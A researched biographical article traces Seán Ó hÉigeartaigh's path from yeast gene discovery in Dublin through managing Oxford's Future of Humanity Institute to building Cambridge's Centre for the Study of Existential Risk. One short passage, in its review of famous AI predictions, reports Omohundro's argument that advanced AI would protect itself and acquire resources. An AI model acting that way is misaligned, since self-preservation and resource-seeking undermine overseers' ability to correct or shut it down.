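# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh: a career from genomics to AI governance at Cambridge

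## The Dublin doctorate: finding genes that others had missed

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is an Irish researcher and research manager who directs AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a University of Cambridge programme on the risks and governance of advanced artificial intelligence. He trained as a geneticist in Dublin and has since spent most of his career running academic programmes on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he gave the examples of an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs and a nuclear war that left any survivors struggling to rebuild civilisation. His later work concentrates on AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them.

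His posts overlap because he helped set up a centre in Cambridge while still working at Oxford. The earlier dates below come from his *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2015, and the later ones from *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP).

- September 2011 to April 2014: academic project manager of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, University of Oxford
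- September 2013 to April 2015: senior academic manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)
- From October 2014: founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), University of Cambridge, where he led the major research projects from 2015 to 2020
- 2021 to 2023: acting director of CSER
- Current post: director of AI:FAR, which CSER runs jointly with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a Cambridge-led centre on AI

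A University of Cambridge biography also lists him as a cofounder of CFI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh earned all of his degrees at Trinity College Dublin. He took a first-class degree in human genetics in 2006 and a first-class postgraduate diploma in statistics in 2007. From 2004 to 2009 he held a Trinity Foundation Scholarship, awarded by competitive examination. He did his doctorate in the laboratory of Kenneth Wolfe, Trinity's professor of genome evolution, and received his PhD in June 2012, nine months after he had started work at Oxford. His 226-page thesis, *Picking the high hanging fruit* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2012), is about the "awkward genes" of its subtitle, which standard methods tend to miss.

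### Why annotators overlook genes

Sequencing a genome produces a long string of DNA letters. Biologists then have to mark where the genes are, a step called annotation. One of their main tools for this is BLAST, a program that compares a sequence with a database of known sequences and lists the closest matches. Each match comes with an E-value, the number of matches at least as good that would be expected by chance in a database of that size. A match with an E-value of 10⁻⁵⁰ is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, while one with an E-value of 5 could easily be.

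BLAST adds up the score of a match along the stretch where two sequences agree, so a very short gene cannot score high however well it matches. The main paper from the doctorate, *Systematic discovery of unannotated genes in 11 yeast species*, by ÓhÉigeartaigh (as journals usually print his surname), Armisén and colleagues (2011), gives the protein L41 as an example. L41 is nearly identical in all the yeasts studied, but it is only 25 amino acids long, and comparing any two versions gives an E-value of only about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, which many annotation procedures would treat as insignificant. Genes that evolve quickly also score poorly, because their sequences have drifted too far apart to match well. Other genes are missed because they are broken into pieces by introns, stretches inside a gene that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein.

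Some genome projects left out every candidate gene shorter than 100 codons (a codon is the three DNA letters that specify one amino acid), because many short stretches of DNA look like genes by chance. But this rule can exclude real genes. The reference database for baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, one of the most heavily studied organisms in biology, listed 131 verified genes below the cutoff.

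These gaps mattered to Wolfe's laboratory because the group wanted to know which genes each yeast lineage had gained or lost, and in a database an unmarked gene looks the same as a lost one. The laboratory maintained the Yeast Gene Order Browser, an online tool that lines up the chromosomes of 11 species so that orthologs, genes in different species that descend from one gene in their common ancestor, appear in the same column. Its members kept noticing holes in the columns, where one species seemed to lack a gene although all the neighbouring genes lined up. When they examined the DNA there, they often found an intact gene.

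### How the software works

SearchDOGS (DOGS stands for Database of Orthologous Genomic Segments) turned that observation into a systematic search. It relies on synteny, the conservation of gene order between species. A true ortholog should sit between the same neighbouring genes as its relatives in other species, whereas a chance match could fall anywhere in the genome. Yeasts suit this method unusually well. The protein sequences of these 11 species are about as diverse as those of all chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, yet their gene order has changed relatively little.

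The team cut each genome into overlapping segments, each made of two neighbouring known genes and the DNA between them. To match segments across species, they used the gene order of an extinct ancestor, which Wolfe's group had reconstructed earlier. Segments from different species corresponded if they fell on the same interval of that order. The program then translated the supposedly empty DNA between two genes in one species into protein and compared it only with the proteins found at the corresponding place in the other species. It kept every match with an E-value below 10. In an ordinary search that cutoff would let in many chance matches, but here the program had already excluded most of the genome by location.

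A weak match in the right place still needed checking. A second program looked in the same stretch of DNA for open reading frames, which are uninterrupted runs of codons between a start signal and a stop signal. SearchDOGS translated each one, searched with the translation back against the known genes in the column, and discarded candidates that did not match or matched over too short a length. The researchers then inspected each remaining candidate by eye, aligned with its presumed relatives, and accepted or rejected it.

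The team then added the accepted genes to the set of known genes and searched again. Repeating the search helped because a newly found gene in one species can be similar enough to an undiscovered gene in a second species to reveal it, even when the gene that started the search was too different. Between rounds, the team also extended the program to handle introns and regions where gene order had changed. After six rounds, the search produced no new candidates.

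According to the paper's statement of contributions, Wolfe conceived the study. Ó hÉigeartaigh and David Armisén, a postdoctoral researcher, each did some of the software design and gene annotation, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also did the statistical analysis and drafted the manuscript. Later biographies that call the software "his" therefore give him a little too much credit, though no more than is usual for a doctoral student who is first author.

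One example is *SAKL0B06622g*, a gene 70 codons long that before 2011 appeared to exist in only one of 11 yeast species, *Lachancea kluyveri*. When the team used it as a query, SearchDOGS found matches in apparently empty DNA in eight other species, with E-values from 4 × 10⁻⁸ up to 0.049. The weakest match would not be convincing by itself, but each of the eight places held an intact reading frame of 61 to 88 codons, and the predicted proteins resembled one another. For one of the eight species, baker's yeast, the team could also check existing data on which stretches of DNA the cell copies into RNA. Eight RNA-derived sequences covered the new gene in the correct direction. The gene is therefore present in at least nine of the 11 species, and the evolutionary question is why it seems to be missing from the other two, rather than how it arose in *L. kluyveri* alone.

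### What the 2011 search found

Over the six cycles, the team added 595 genes to the database. *S. bayanus*, a close relative of baker's yeast with a poorly annotated genome, accounted for 258 of them, and every species gained at least two. The two in *S. cerevisiae* surprised the researchers because so many people had already searched that genome. One was the counterpart of *SAKL0B06622g*. The other had been missed because the reference sequence contains a frameshift, a missing or extra letter that changes how the rest of the gene is read. Other sequences of the same strain don't have this frameshift.

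The new genes were mostly small, as expected from the reasoning about BLAST. About 38% were under 100 codons long, compared with about 3% of the genes in the existing annotations of two of the better-studied species.

Several of the finds were biologically important. The team identified ten unmarked genes for a-factor, a mating pheromone only 32 to 38 amino acids long, including a second copy in *Kluyveromyces lactis* that an earlier group had missed while deliberately disabling the first. The search also showed that two genes in baker's yeast, *ABC1* and *YBR230W-A*, are related, which a direct comparison could not have revealed because they have no sequence in common. Both match parts of a single longer gene in other yeasts. An ancient doubling of the whole genome had left two copies of that gene, after which one copy lost its first part and the other lost its second. Relationships that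 direct comparison misses are not especially rare. In 135 of the 5,108 columns with at least two genes, or 2.6%, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found at least one pair of orthologs that BLAST could not match to each other at all.

The best check on the 595 genes came from *Ashbya gossypii*, another species with a carefully annotated genome. SearchDOGS proposed 17 new genes there, and a separate project that resequenced and reannotated the genome independently found 15 of them. This result is strong, but it covers few genes and comes from a genome that was already well annotated. It is weaker evidence for the 258 in *S. bayanus*, for which no comparable check existed.

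The team also compared two kinds of mutation in every new gene, those that alter the protein and those that leave it unchanged. In all cases the protein-altering kind was proportionally rarer, a sign that natural selection has been preserving the protein. This is good evidence that the sequences were once working genes, but weaker evidence that all of them still are, because a gene that stopped working recently would show the same pattern. The researchers acknowledged that the method's one substantial problem was telling shortened but functional genes from dead ones. For 37 of the 595 genes, they had to assume that a single frameshift or stop signal in the middle of the gene was a sequencing error. Most of the new genes had no known function.

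SearchDOGS needs a known gene in at least one species to start from, so even repeated searches cannot find a gene that nobody has marked in any species. The team tried to get round this by comparing raw translated DNA sequences with each other, but got a great many spurious matches and no new genes.

### Candida and bacteria

Geraldine Butler's laboratory, across the city at University College Dublin, gave the software its first outside test. The laboratory had built a sister tool to the yeast browser for *Candida* and related yeasts, some of which cause serious infections in people. In *Comparative Genome Analysis and Gene Finding in Candida Species Using CGOB* (2013), Maguire, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues ran two rounds of SearchDOGS on 13 genomes, checked all the predictions by hand, and found 1,525 new genes, 43% of them under 100 amino acids.

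An omission in one genome could spread to others. The gene *LSM5*, whose protein helps process and break down RNA, was missing from the annotations of seven genomes. It is short, and the original annotators had overlooked it in *Candida albicans*, the species that then served as the model for annotating most of the others. *TOM5*, which helps bring proteins into the cell's mitochondria, was missing from ten genomes although its sequence hardly varies between species. The program added far fewer genes to genomes that had been annotated more carefully. The three whose annotators had already used RNA data, gene order or extensive manual work gained only seven, eight and 12 genes, while several of the automatically annotated ones gained around 200. If the program had been producing false genes at a steady rate, it should have added more to the well-annotated genomes too.

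Researchers outside Dublin also used the browser itself. *The Candida Genome Database*, a paper describing a standard reference resource for researchers on these species, reports that the database takes its ortholog groupings from Butler's tool. This is evidence that the browser as a whole is useful, and SearchDOGS was one of several contributions to it.

A biography from Ó hÉigeartaigh's early years in Cambridge, Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment's *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, credits SearchDOGS with discovering over a thousand missing genes across yeast species. The two yeast papers support this claim, reporting 2,120 between them. However, these totals count a gene once for every genome in which it was missing. *TOM5* alone accounts for ten, and the *Candida* total includes two strains of *C. albicans* as separate genomes. The number of distinct gene families is smaller,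 and neither paper's total gives it. The biography also quotes unnamed reviewers who expected the software to find "very wide application", but this is a forecast and should carry little weight.

The 2011 paper suggested bacteria as the natural next step, since their genes rarely contain introns and sit close together, and warned that the method would suit mammals poorly. The yeast program depended on a database that Wolfe's group had corrected by hand for years, and researchers working on other groups of organisms would have nothing like it. The bacterial version, described in *SearchDOGS bacteria, software that provides automated identification of potentially missed genes* (Óhéigeartaigh, Armisén and colleagues, 2014), needs only standard annotation files, from which it automatically works out which genes correspond. Anyone can download it and run it on unpublished or confidential data.

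In one strain of *Shigella boydii*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, the program found 155 candidate genes, 56 of them shorter than 60 codons. The researchers report that it was more sensitive than the annotation software then available, meaning that it caught a larger share of real genes. A sensitive program can also flag sequences that aren't genes, so some of the 155 candidates may not be real. When the paper came out, its first author had been working in Oxford for two and a half years.

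## Oxford, 2011 to 2015: managing the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, including existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, and the university housed it in the Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford closed it in April 2024. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there almost from the start, then wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Sandberg (2024) recalls early years when Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, who sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills.

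Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in September 2011 as academic project manager of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, a new programme within FHI. Its best-known work is a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, which claimed that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. In September 2013 he also became senior academic manager of FHI as a whole. In his CV, he describes himself as acting as a deputy director from 2011. From 2013 he also worked part-time for CSER in Cambridge, and Sandberg jokes that he was the only person known to be able to work on the bus between the two cities.

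### What the job involved

Bostrom wanted his researchers to have as few distractions as possible. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that they did not have to teach and faced less and less pressure to publish in conventional journals. Between 2011 and 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh handled much of the institute's administrative work, which included hiring people, managing the budget, applying for grants, running conferences and dealing with the university.

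In 2024, during an argument about why FHI had closed, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an example of how he had dealt with the university. By his account, when he arrived, FHI staff regarded the faculty's head of administration as a tyrant who blocked whatever they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know him and began meeting him once a month to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them were possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Skipping these steps had made a lot of extra work for the administrator. Afterwards the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem that had left a researcher's wife stuck at an airport.

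According to his CV, FHI's full-time staff rose from 5 to 16, its annual budget more than doubled, and from January 2013 he led fundraising efforts that brought in over £6 million in total. He also put in place a team of managers, including a director of research and a director of operations, who took over his duties when he left. The CV was meant to present his career well, and its figures can be only partly checked against Sandberg's report.

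Sandberg gives no headcount for those years. He mentions three researchers near the beginning and about 40 staff at the peak, just before the pandemic, so 16 in 2015 is plausible but unconfirmed. The budget could well have doubled. The Oxford Martin School, the interdisciplinary school that Martin had funded, gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year, and £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, which is at least £400,000 a year. The insurer Amlin added £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. But FHI secured the second Martin School grant in 2011, the year Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived to manage the programme it paid for. He dates his own start in fundraising to 2013, so other people had probably raised a good part of the new money.

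The £6 million cannot all have gone to FHI. The Martin School, Amlin and private donors together gave it a little over £4 million up to 2016, much of it before 2013. FHI won two more large grants after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, but even these do not make up the difference. The CV lists £2.9 million in grants for work at Cambridge and another £1 million for an AI policy centre shared with Oxford, so a large share of the total was probably for Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh was a co-investigator on all of these grants, so he shared the credit for them.

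### Insurance, priorities and a conference

Amlin paid FHI to research whether the insurance industry's reliance on the same few catastrophe models created a systemic risk, a threat to the stability of the entire market like the one behind the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Insurers use these computer models to set prices and decide how much capital they need, so a flaw in one model could lead many companies into the same mistake at once.

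The Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced a three-year project with three full-time researchers and a project leader, under Bostrom's direction. Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired the steering committee. The main result, a white paper by thirty academics and people from the industry, *Systemic risk of modelling in insurance* (2015), came out seven months after he left. It proposed a scorecard that firms and regulators could use to measure how much systemic risk their modelling introduces. The Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015) suggests that the scorecard might eventually become part of the industry's toolkit.

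Amlin supplied about a fifth of FHI's income between 2005 and 2016, so the collaboration worked as fundraising, but its value to FHI's own research is more doubtful. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit, and believes it was the first industry collaboration by Oxford's philosophy department. FHI later handed the work over to another Oxford institute.

The Global Priorities Project was closer to FHI's interests. FHI ran it with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The project's lead researcher was the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. Grace (2014), in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*, records that he planned to try several types of project and then continue with the most valuable. Most of the work would be research on how to set priorities, with recommendations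 to follow. In the same year Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cotton-Barratt, Bostrom and four others wrote the policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, which the UK government had requested, according to the CV. The project ended in 2016, when FHI and the centre's own research team absorbed it, according to a history of the Centre for Effective Altruism on the Longterm Wiki.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's part in the Winter Intelligence conference of December 2012 is better documented. FHI held the conference, on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, at St Anne's College alongside the annual meeting of researchers trying to build such systems. His colleague Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, credits himself and Bostrom with the academic side and Ó hÉigeartaigh with the organisation. Most of the roughly 150 people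 at the main AGI meeting also came to FHI's event. The organisers received 39 papers and accepted 11 after double-blind review. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes it in his CV as the largest conference of its kind held in Europe up to then.

### Checking old predictions about AI

His main research paper on AI from these years appeared in a journal issue based on the conference. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined how far forecasts about human-level AI should be trusted. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at FHI, was the corresponding author. Kaj Sotala did little of the writing, by his own account in a reply to Armstrong's online announcement. It is unclear how much Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote.

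The authors defined a prediction as any statement about future AI that evidence could prove false. They sorted predictions into dates, scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field or its obstacles. To assess a prediction, they first restated it in a testable form, then looked for its hidden assumptions.

They devised a new check for forecasts that extend a historical pattern, which was to imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the pattern would still have held. Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power, did well because it is hard to think of a plausible recent history in which technological civilisation survived and computers did not keep improving. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which used the timing of past transformations such as farming and industry to predict the next one, did badly because those transformations could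 easily have happened much earlier or later.

The authors then considered how much a forecast depended on the forecaster's judgement. Research on expertise finds that experts do well when their tasks repeat and they quickly learn whether they were right, but people who forecast AI have neither advantage. The kind of work that remains also matters. Managers can often estimate how long a known method will take if people keep working at it, but it is hard to predict when someone will have a new idea. The authors gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was then unsolved.

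They assessed predicted dates using a collection of 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for AI's arrival. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, even with predictions beyond 2100 excluded. Over a third of the forecasters predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala had published this analysis earlier, without Ó hÉigeartaigh, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a recent review of the field, still cites that earlier paper.

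The rest of the paper examines five famous predictions. The 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave AI its name, came from leading experts with a careful plan, but they badly underestimated the difficulty. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly warned that ambiguous language and context would defeat the methods of the time, although he went too far in suggesting that computers were close to their limits. People at the time would have had good reason to trust the Dartmouth proposal over Dreyfus. Even the intuitions behind John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about whether computers can understand anything, yielded some testable claims.

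The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. Armstrong and his colleagues split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. The volunteers made 531 judgements and rated the statement true or weakly true in 42% of them. One volunteer supplied almost a third of the judgements, but averaging the results by volunteer hardly changed them. The researchers found 42% impressive for such specific claims. They were much less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessments, one of which counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct.

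The last case was the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it reach whatever goal it had. The authors accepted that this could happen, but thought the claim that it very probably would needed further assumptions, since plenty of intelligent humans do not behave this way.

They concluded that all the predictors had been overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert intuition. Five predictions chosen because they were famous are thin support for such broad conclusions, and the authors admit that reconstructing someone's unstated assumptions is partly subjective. The evidence on dates is stronger, and it is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of when AI will arrive, whether soon or late.

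### The argument over FHI's closure

FHI closed on 16 April 2024, nine years after Ó hÉigeartaigh left. The Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts. Former members disagree about who was mainly responsible for the closure.

Bostrom blames a stifling bureaucracy. He told Ough that by 2019 or 2020 the faculty was bringing in rules and procedures "to throw sand into the gears", and that he wished he had closed FHI himself at that point. Sandberg reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, a researcher found a donor willing to fund an expansion of his COVID-19 forecasting project, but the university's rules made the money too difficult to accept.

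Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this version left out much of the story. In 2024 he wrote that Bostrom's handling of the faculty was probably the biggest single cause of the closure. In a comment quoted by Ough, he said that "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He admired Bostrom for protecting the institute's intellectual independence, but thought that most of the fights with the faculty had little to do with it and used up goodwill that FHI needed elsewhere. He also said that FHI praised people, especially administrators, for working extremely long hours instead of fixing the causes, and that this culture contributed to his decision to leave. Bostrom gave this kind of praise in a tribute in Sandberg's report, where he celebrated the "heroic efforts" of the administrative team, including a colleague who worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks.

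He said Oxford had behaved very badly at times, though not much worse than he would expect of such an old and large institution. He acknowledged that his frustration might be colouring his judgement.

Other insiders support part of his account. Sandberg, otherwise very critical of the faculty, concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. In his August 2021 resignation letter to Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt criticized him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. But some of the conflict might have arisen under any director. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

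Ough points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a newer and more conventional centre, survived in the same faculty, which would suggest that FHI's conduct made the difference. That comparison is weaker now because the Global Priorities Institute appears to have closed too. Its website now offers news of "any future research endeavours" that continue its mission.

Oxford's public statement says that the university decided to close FHI after one of its regular reviews of how best to organise its research, and that it recognises the institute's important contribution. This does not settle why FHI closed. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. In 2023, Oxford had suspended and investigated him over a racist email he wrote in 1996, before accepting his apology as sincere. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision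 to close FHI, and the university said that it had not.

Ó hÉigeartaigh left five years before the hiring freeze, so he is a better witness to how the trouble began than to how it ended. Several of FHI's staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The monthly meetings are good evidence that cooperation could work in 2011, but Ó hÉigeartaigh expected that the friction had later become too entrenched for the same approach to work.

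## Cambridge, 2013 to 2023: building the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Three people founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk: Huw Price, Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh's job was to get it running, at first part-time from Oxford and later as founding executive director.

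### The first money

Soon after the announcement, Price contacted FHI to suggest that the two groups apply for academic grants together. In January 2013 they asked the European Research Council to fund "A New Science of Existential Risk", a five-year programme that would have paid for CSER's first research team. Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead it jointly. The application passed the first two rounds but failed at a very late stage. It had always been unlikely to succeed, because it asked for a lot of money for a subject that was not a traditional academic discipline. A bid to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council that autumn also ranked highly but was not funded.

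In the meantime CSER relied on a donation from Tallinn. The money paid for lectures, workshops and more grant applications. It also bought part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI, which could then hire part-time staff to take over some of his work. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to house CSER and provide logistical support. In August 2013 Ó hÉigeartaigh announced that he would be acting manager for the next six to 12 months, and in October 2014 he became executive director.

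By 2015 the applications were succeeding. In his CV, Ó hÉigeartaigh lists £1.8 million for a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risks, £0.8 million from several funders for Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk, and £0.3 million for work on technological risk and the global environment. The funder's record of the largest award, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, gives the amount as $2,744,668, about £1.8 million at the time, for the three years from October 2015.

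A later CRASSH biography describes Ó hÉigeartaigh as the principal investigator on CSER's research projects, but the foundation names Price as the director of this grant. The biography also credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with securing the centre's funding and recruiting its researchers. There is good evidence for the recruiting because he did much of it in public.

### Hiring for a field without a department

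In March 2015 CSER advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers. In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh invited people from any relevant discipline to send a research proposal of up to 1,500 words. One reader asked what a relevant discipline was, since the three academics named in the advertisement were an economist, a conservation biologist and someone with a doctorate in geography. The reader also wondered who would supervise a researcher whose field nobody at the centre shared, and what sort of job that researcher could get two years later.

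Price replied that he expected the researchers to publish mainly in the journals of their home fields, where they would bring these risks to the attention of new colleagues, and that most would go on to careers in those fields. Ó hÉigeartaigh said he would arrange supervision case by case. He described a candidate who had wanted to study the technical risks and politics of a proposal to cool the planet with sulphate particles. CSER could supervise the politics but not the climate modelling, so it arranged for a specialist in Germany to advise on that part. The funder turned the project down, so the arrangement was never tried.

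In a comment under *One week left for CSER researcher applications*, Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the ten strongest candidates in the open call came in roughly equal numbers from the existential risk community, ordinary academic job listings, and specialist networks he had contacted himself. He thought everyone he hired was new to the subject. He also found the search so much work that he did not expect to repeat it on that scale.

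CSER grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. The team included several philosophers, a specialist in biotechnology governance and a scholar of disaster law. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged the problems that came with this growth. Most of the grants could not be spent on project managers, communications staff or administrators, so the centre had far fewer of them than similar organisations. He had built up a team of managers at FHI but was short of them at CSER. He apologised to the effective altruism community for communicating so little during an exceptionally busy year.

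CSER's existing grants would run out in September 2018, so Ó hÉigeartaigh planned to spend the next two years looking for funding beyond that date instead of expanding much further. Much of the early money had gone to philosophy and social science, partly because of the founders' reputations and the opportunities open to them. He expected later grants to pay for more scientists and technologists.

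CSER survived the 2018 deadline. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, matching donations and several renewals, which allowed the centre to continue and expand its research from 2019 to 2024. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a successor to CSER's first project, this time directed by Rees. The move towards science was only partial. The three people CSER hired for the new project had trained in geoscience, engineering and molecular biology, but their jobs were in public communication, research assistance to Rees, and policy.

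### Scanning for surprises in biological engineering

Horizon scanning is a structured way of asking experts which little-noticed emerging developments may matter. William Sutherland, the conservation biologist in the 2015 advertisement, had run such exercises in his own field for years, and CSER applied the method to biological engineering. The results appeared in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017).

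About 30 specialists from Europe and the United States took part. They began with 70 possible issues and cut the list to 20 over several rounds. To stay on the list, an issue had to be emerging, capable of having a global impact, and relatively unknown outside the field. The participants also sorted the issues by when they were likely to become important. They expected human genome editing to matter within five years, along with new kinds of gene drive, a technique for spreading a gene through a wild population. They placed the use of engineered organisms to make illegal drugs five to ten years away. Other issues were mainly about who controls the biology, such as changing models of ownership in biotechnology.

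CSER researchers presented the paper to a meeting of Biological Weapons Convention member countries in 2017 and to scientific advisers at the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban in 2018. The scan reached people who could use it, but this is not evidence that any of them changed a policy because of it.

The scan's accuracy is hard to judge because most of its 20 issues were not predictions that evidence could prove false. The list included technologies for responding quickly to new pandemics, two years before COVID-19, but many people were already worried about pandemics. A scan's results also depend on who takes part. CSER repeated the exercise in October 2019 under the researcher Luke Kemp, with 38 participants from a wider range of countries. They produced a new list of 20 issues, including the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain and the regulation of genomic data.

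### A bibliography that updates itself

Bostrom argued in 2013 that scholars had neglected human extinction, pointing out that Scopus, a database of academic papers, held about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), object that this result depends on the choice of words. Their own search for "genocide" found 7,166 papers, and there is a great deal of research on particular dangers such as nuclear war. Counting search results is a crude method for either side, but CSER's experience supports Schuster and Woods on the main point, since its researchers had more relevant work than they could read.

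Their answer was The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), an online bibliography led by Gorm Shackelford. It borrows from the systematic review, a method common in medicine, in which researchers collect all the studies on a question according to fixed rules. Reading thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies qualify is slow, so TERRA divided the work among many volunteers, used machine learning to automate some of it, and added new publications every month. According to CSER, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts in the first ten months.

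The team acknowledged that several challenges remained before anyone could use these methods in a full systematic review. One is that people have to agree on what counts as existential risk research, and a program trained on their decisions will also reproduce their blind spots.

Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored both projects but led neither. He is fifth of 19 authors on the bibliography paper, and in the 2017 scan he is in the alphabetical part of the 29-author list. His larger contribution was probably to the centre that made them possible, which had hired Bonnie Wintle, the scan's first author, to work on this kind of exercise.

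### Criticism from inside the field

One of the most substantial criticisms of existential risk studies, *Democratising Risk* (2021), came from two people in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp. Cremer was a researcher at FHI, and Kemp, who ran the second horizon scan, had written the bibliography paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. They argue that a single outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", has dominated the field. It draws on transhumanism, the hope of using technology to overcome human limits; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and total utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the total amount of well-being they contain.

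Cremer and Kemp reconstruct the approach as a chain of reasoning. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, so failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. People today therefore have a duty to make sure humanity gets there, by exceptional means if necessary. Cremer and Kemp accept that not everyone who takes this approach holds all of these views.

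Their main objection is that this reasoning builds a disputed moral view into the definition of the risk. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but far fewer people would call it a catastrophe if humanity lived on contentedly without ever settling other planets. They also fear that stakes this high can make almost any emergency measure seem justified. They recommend studying how catastrophes happen separately from the ethics of which future is best, learning more from established risk assessment methods, and giving a wider range of people a say in the field's policy recommendations.

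The point about definitions is strong against Bostrom, who included the permanent loss of humanity's potential in his original definition of existential risk. It is weaker against CSER, which by 2020 described its subject as risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. But this narrower definition leaves out outcomes such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which people could survive but which many who reject transhumanism would still consider a disaster.

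CSER's own researchers had already conceded part of the case about methods. In a paper summarised in the centre's 2020 report, they reviewed attempts to quantify existential risks, found that the field still often relied on poorly made estimates when better ones existed, and called for a more critical attitude to such figures. The argument about politics also continued at CSER. In 2023 Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, who both later appear on the centre's staff and affiliate list, warned in the journal *Global Policy* that powerful states could use the language of protecting humanity to pursue their own interests. Kemp remained a research affiliate after leaving the staff. CSER therefore seems to have treated this criticism as part of its subject, although that is different from adopting the reforms that Cremer and Kemp proposed.

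### Who ran CSER, and when

CSER used several titles for its leaders, and Ó hÉigeartaigh held two of them at different times. Biographies of him tend to treat these roles as one.

| Title | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Academic director | Huw Price | in post by 2015 |
| Executive director | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | from October 2014 |
| Executive director | Catherine Rhodes | 2019 to 2021 |
| Acting or interim director | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | 2021 to 2023 |
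| Director | Matthew Connelly | July 2023 to January 2025 |
| Director | S. M. Amadae | from March 2025 |

CSaP credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with leading CSER's major research projects from 2015 to 2020, but this describes his work, not a job title. CSER's *Catherine Rhodes* shows that Rhodes, a specialist in biotechnology governance, had become executive director by 2019. She had spent the previous three years as an academic project manager, the kind of post he had said CSER badly needed.

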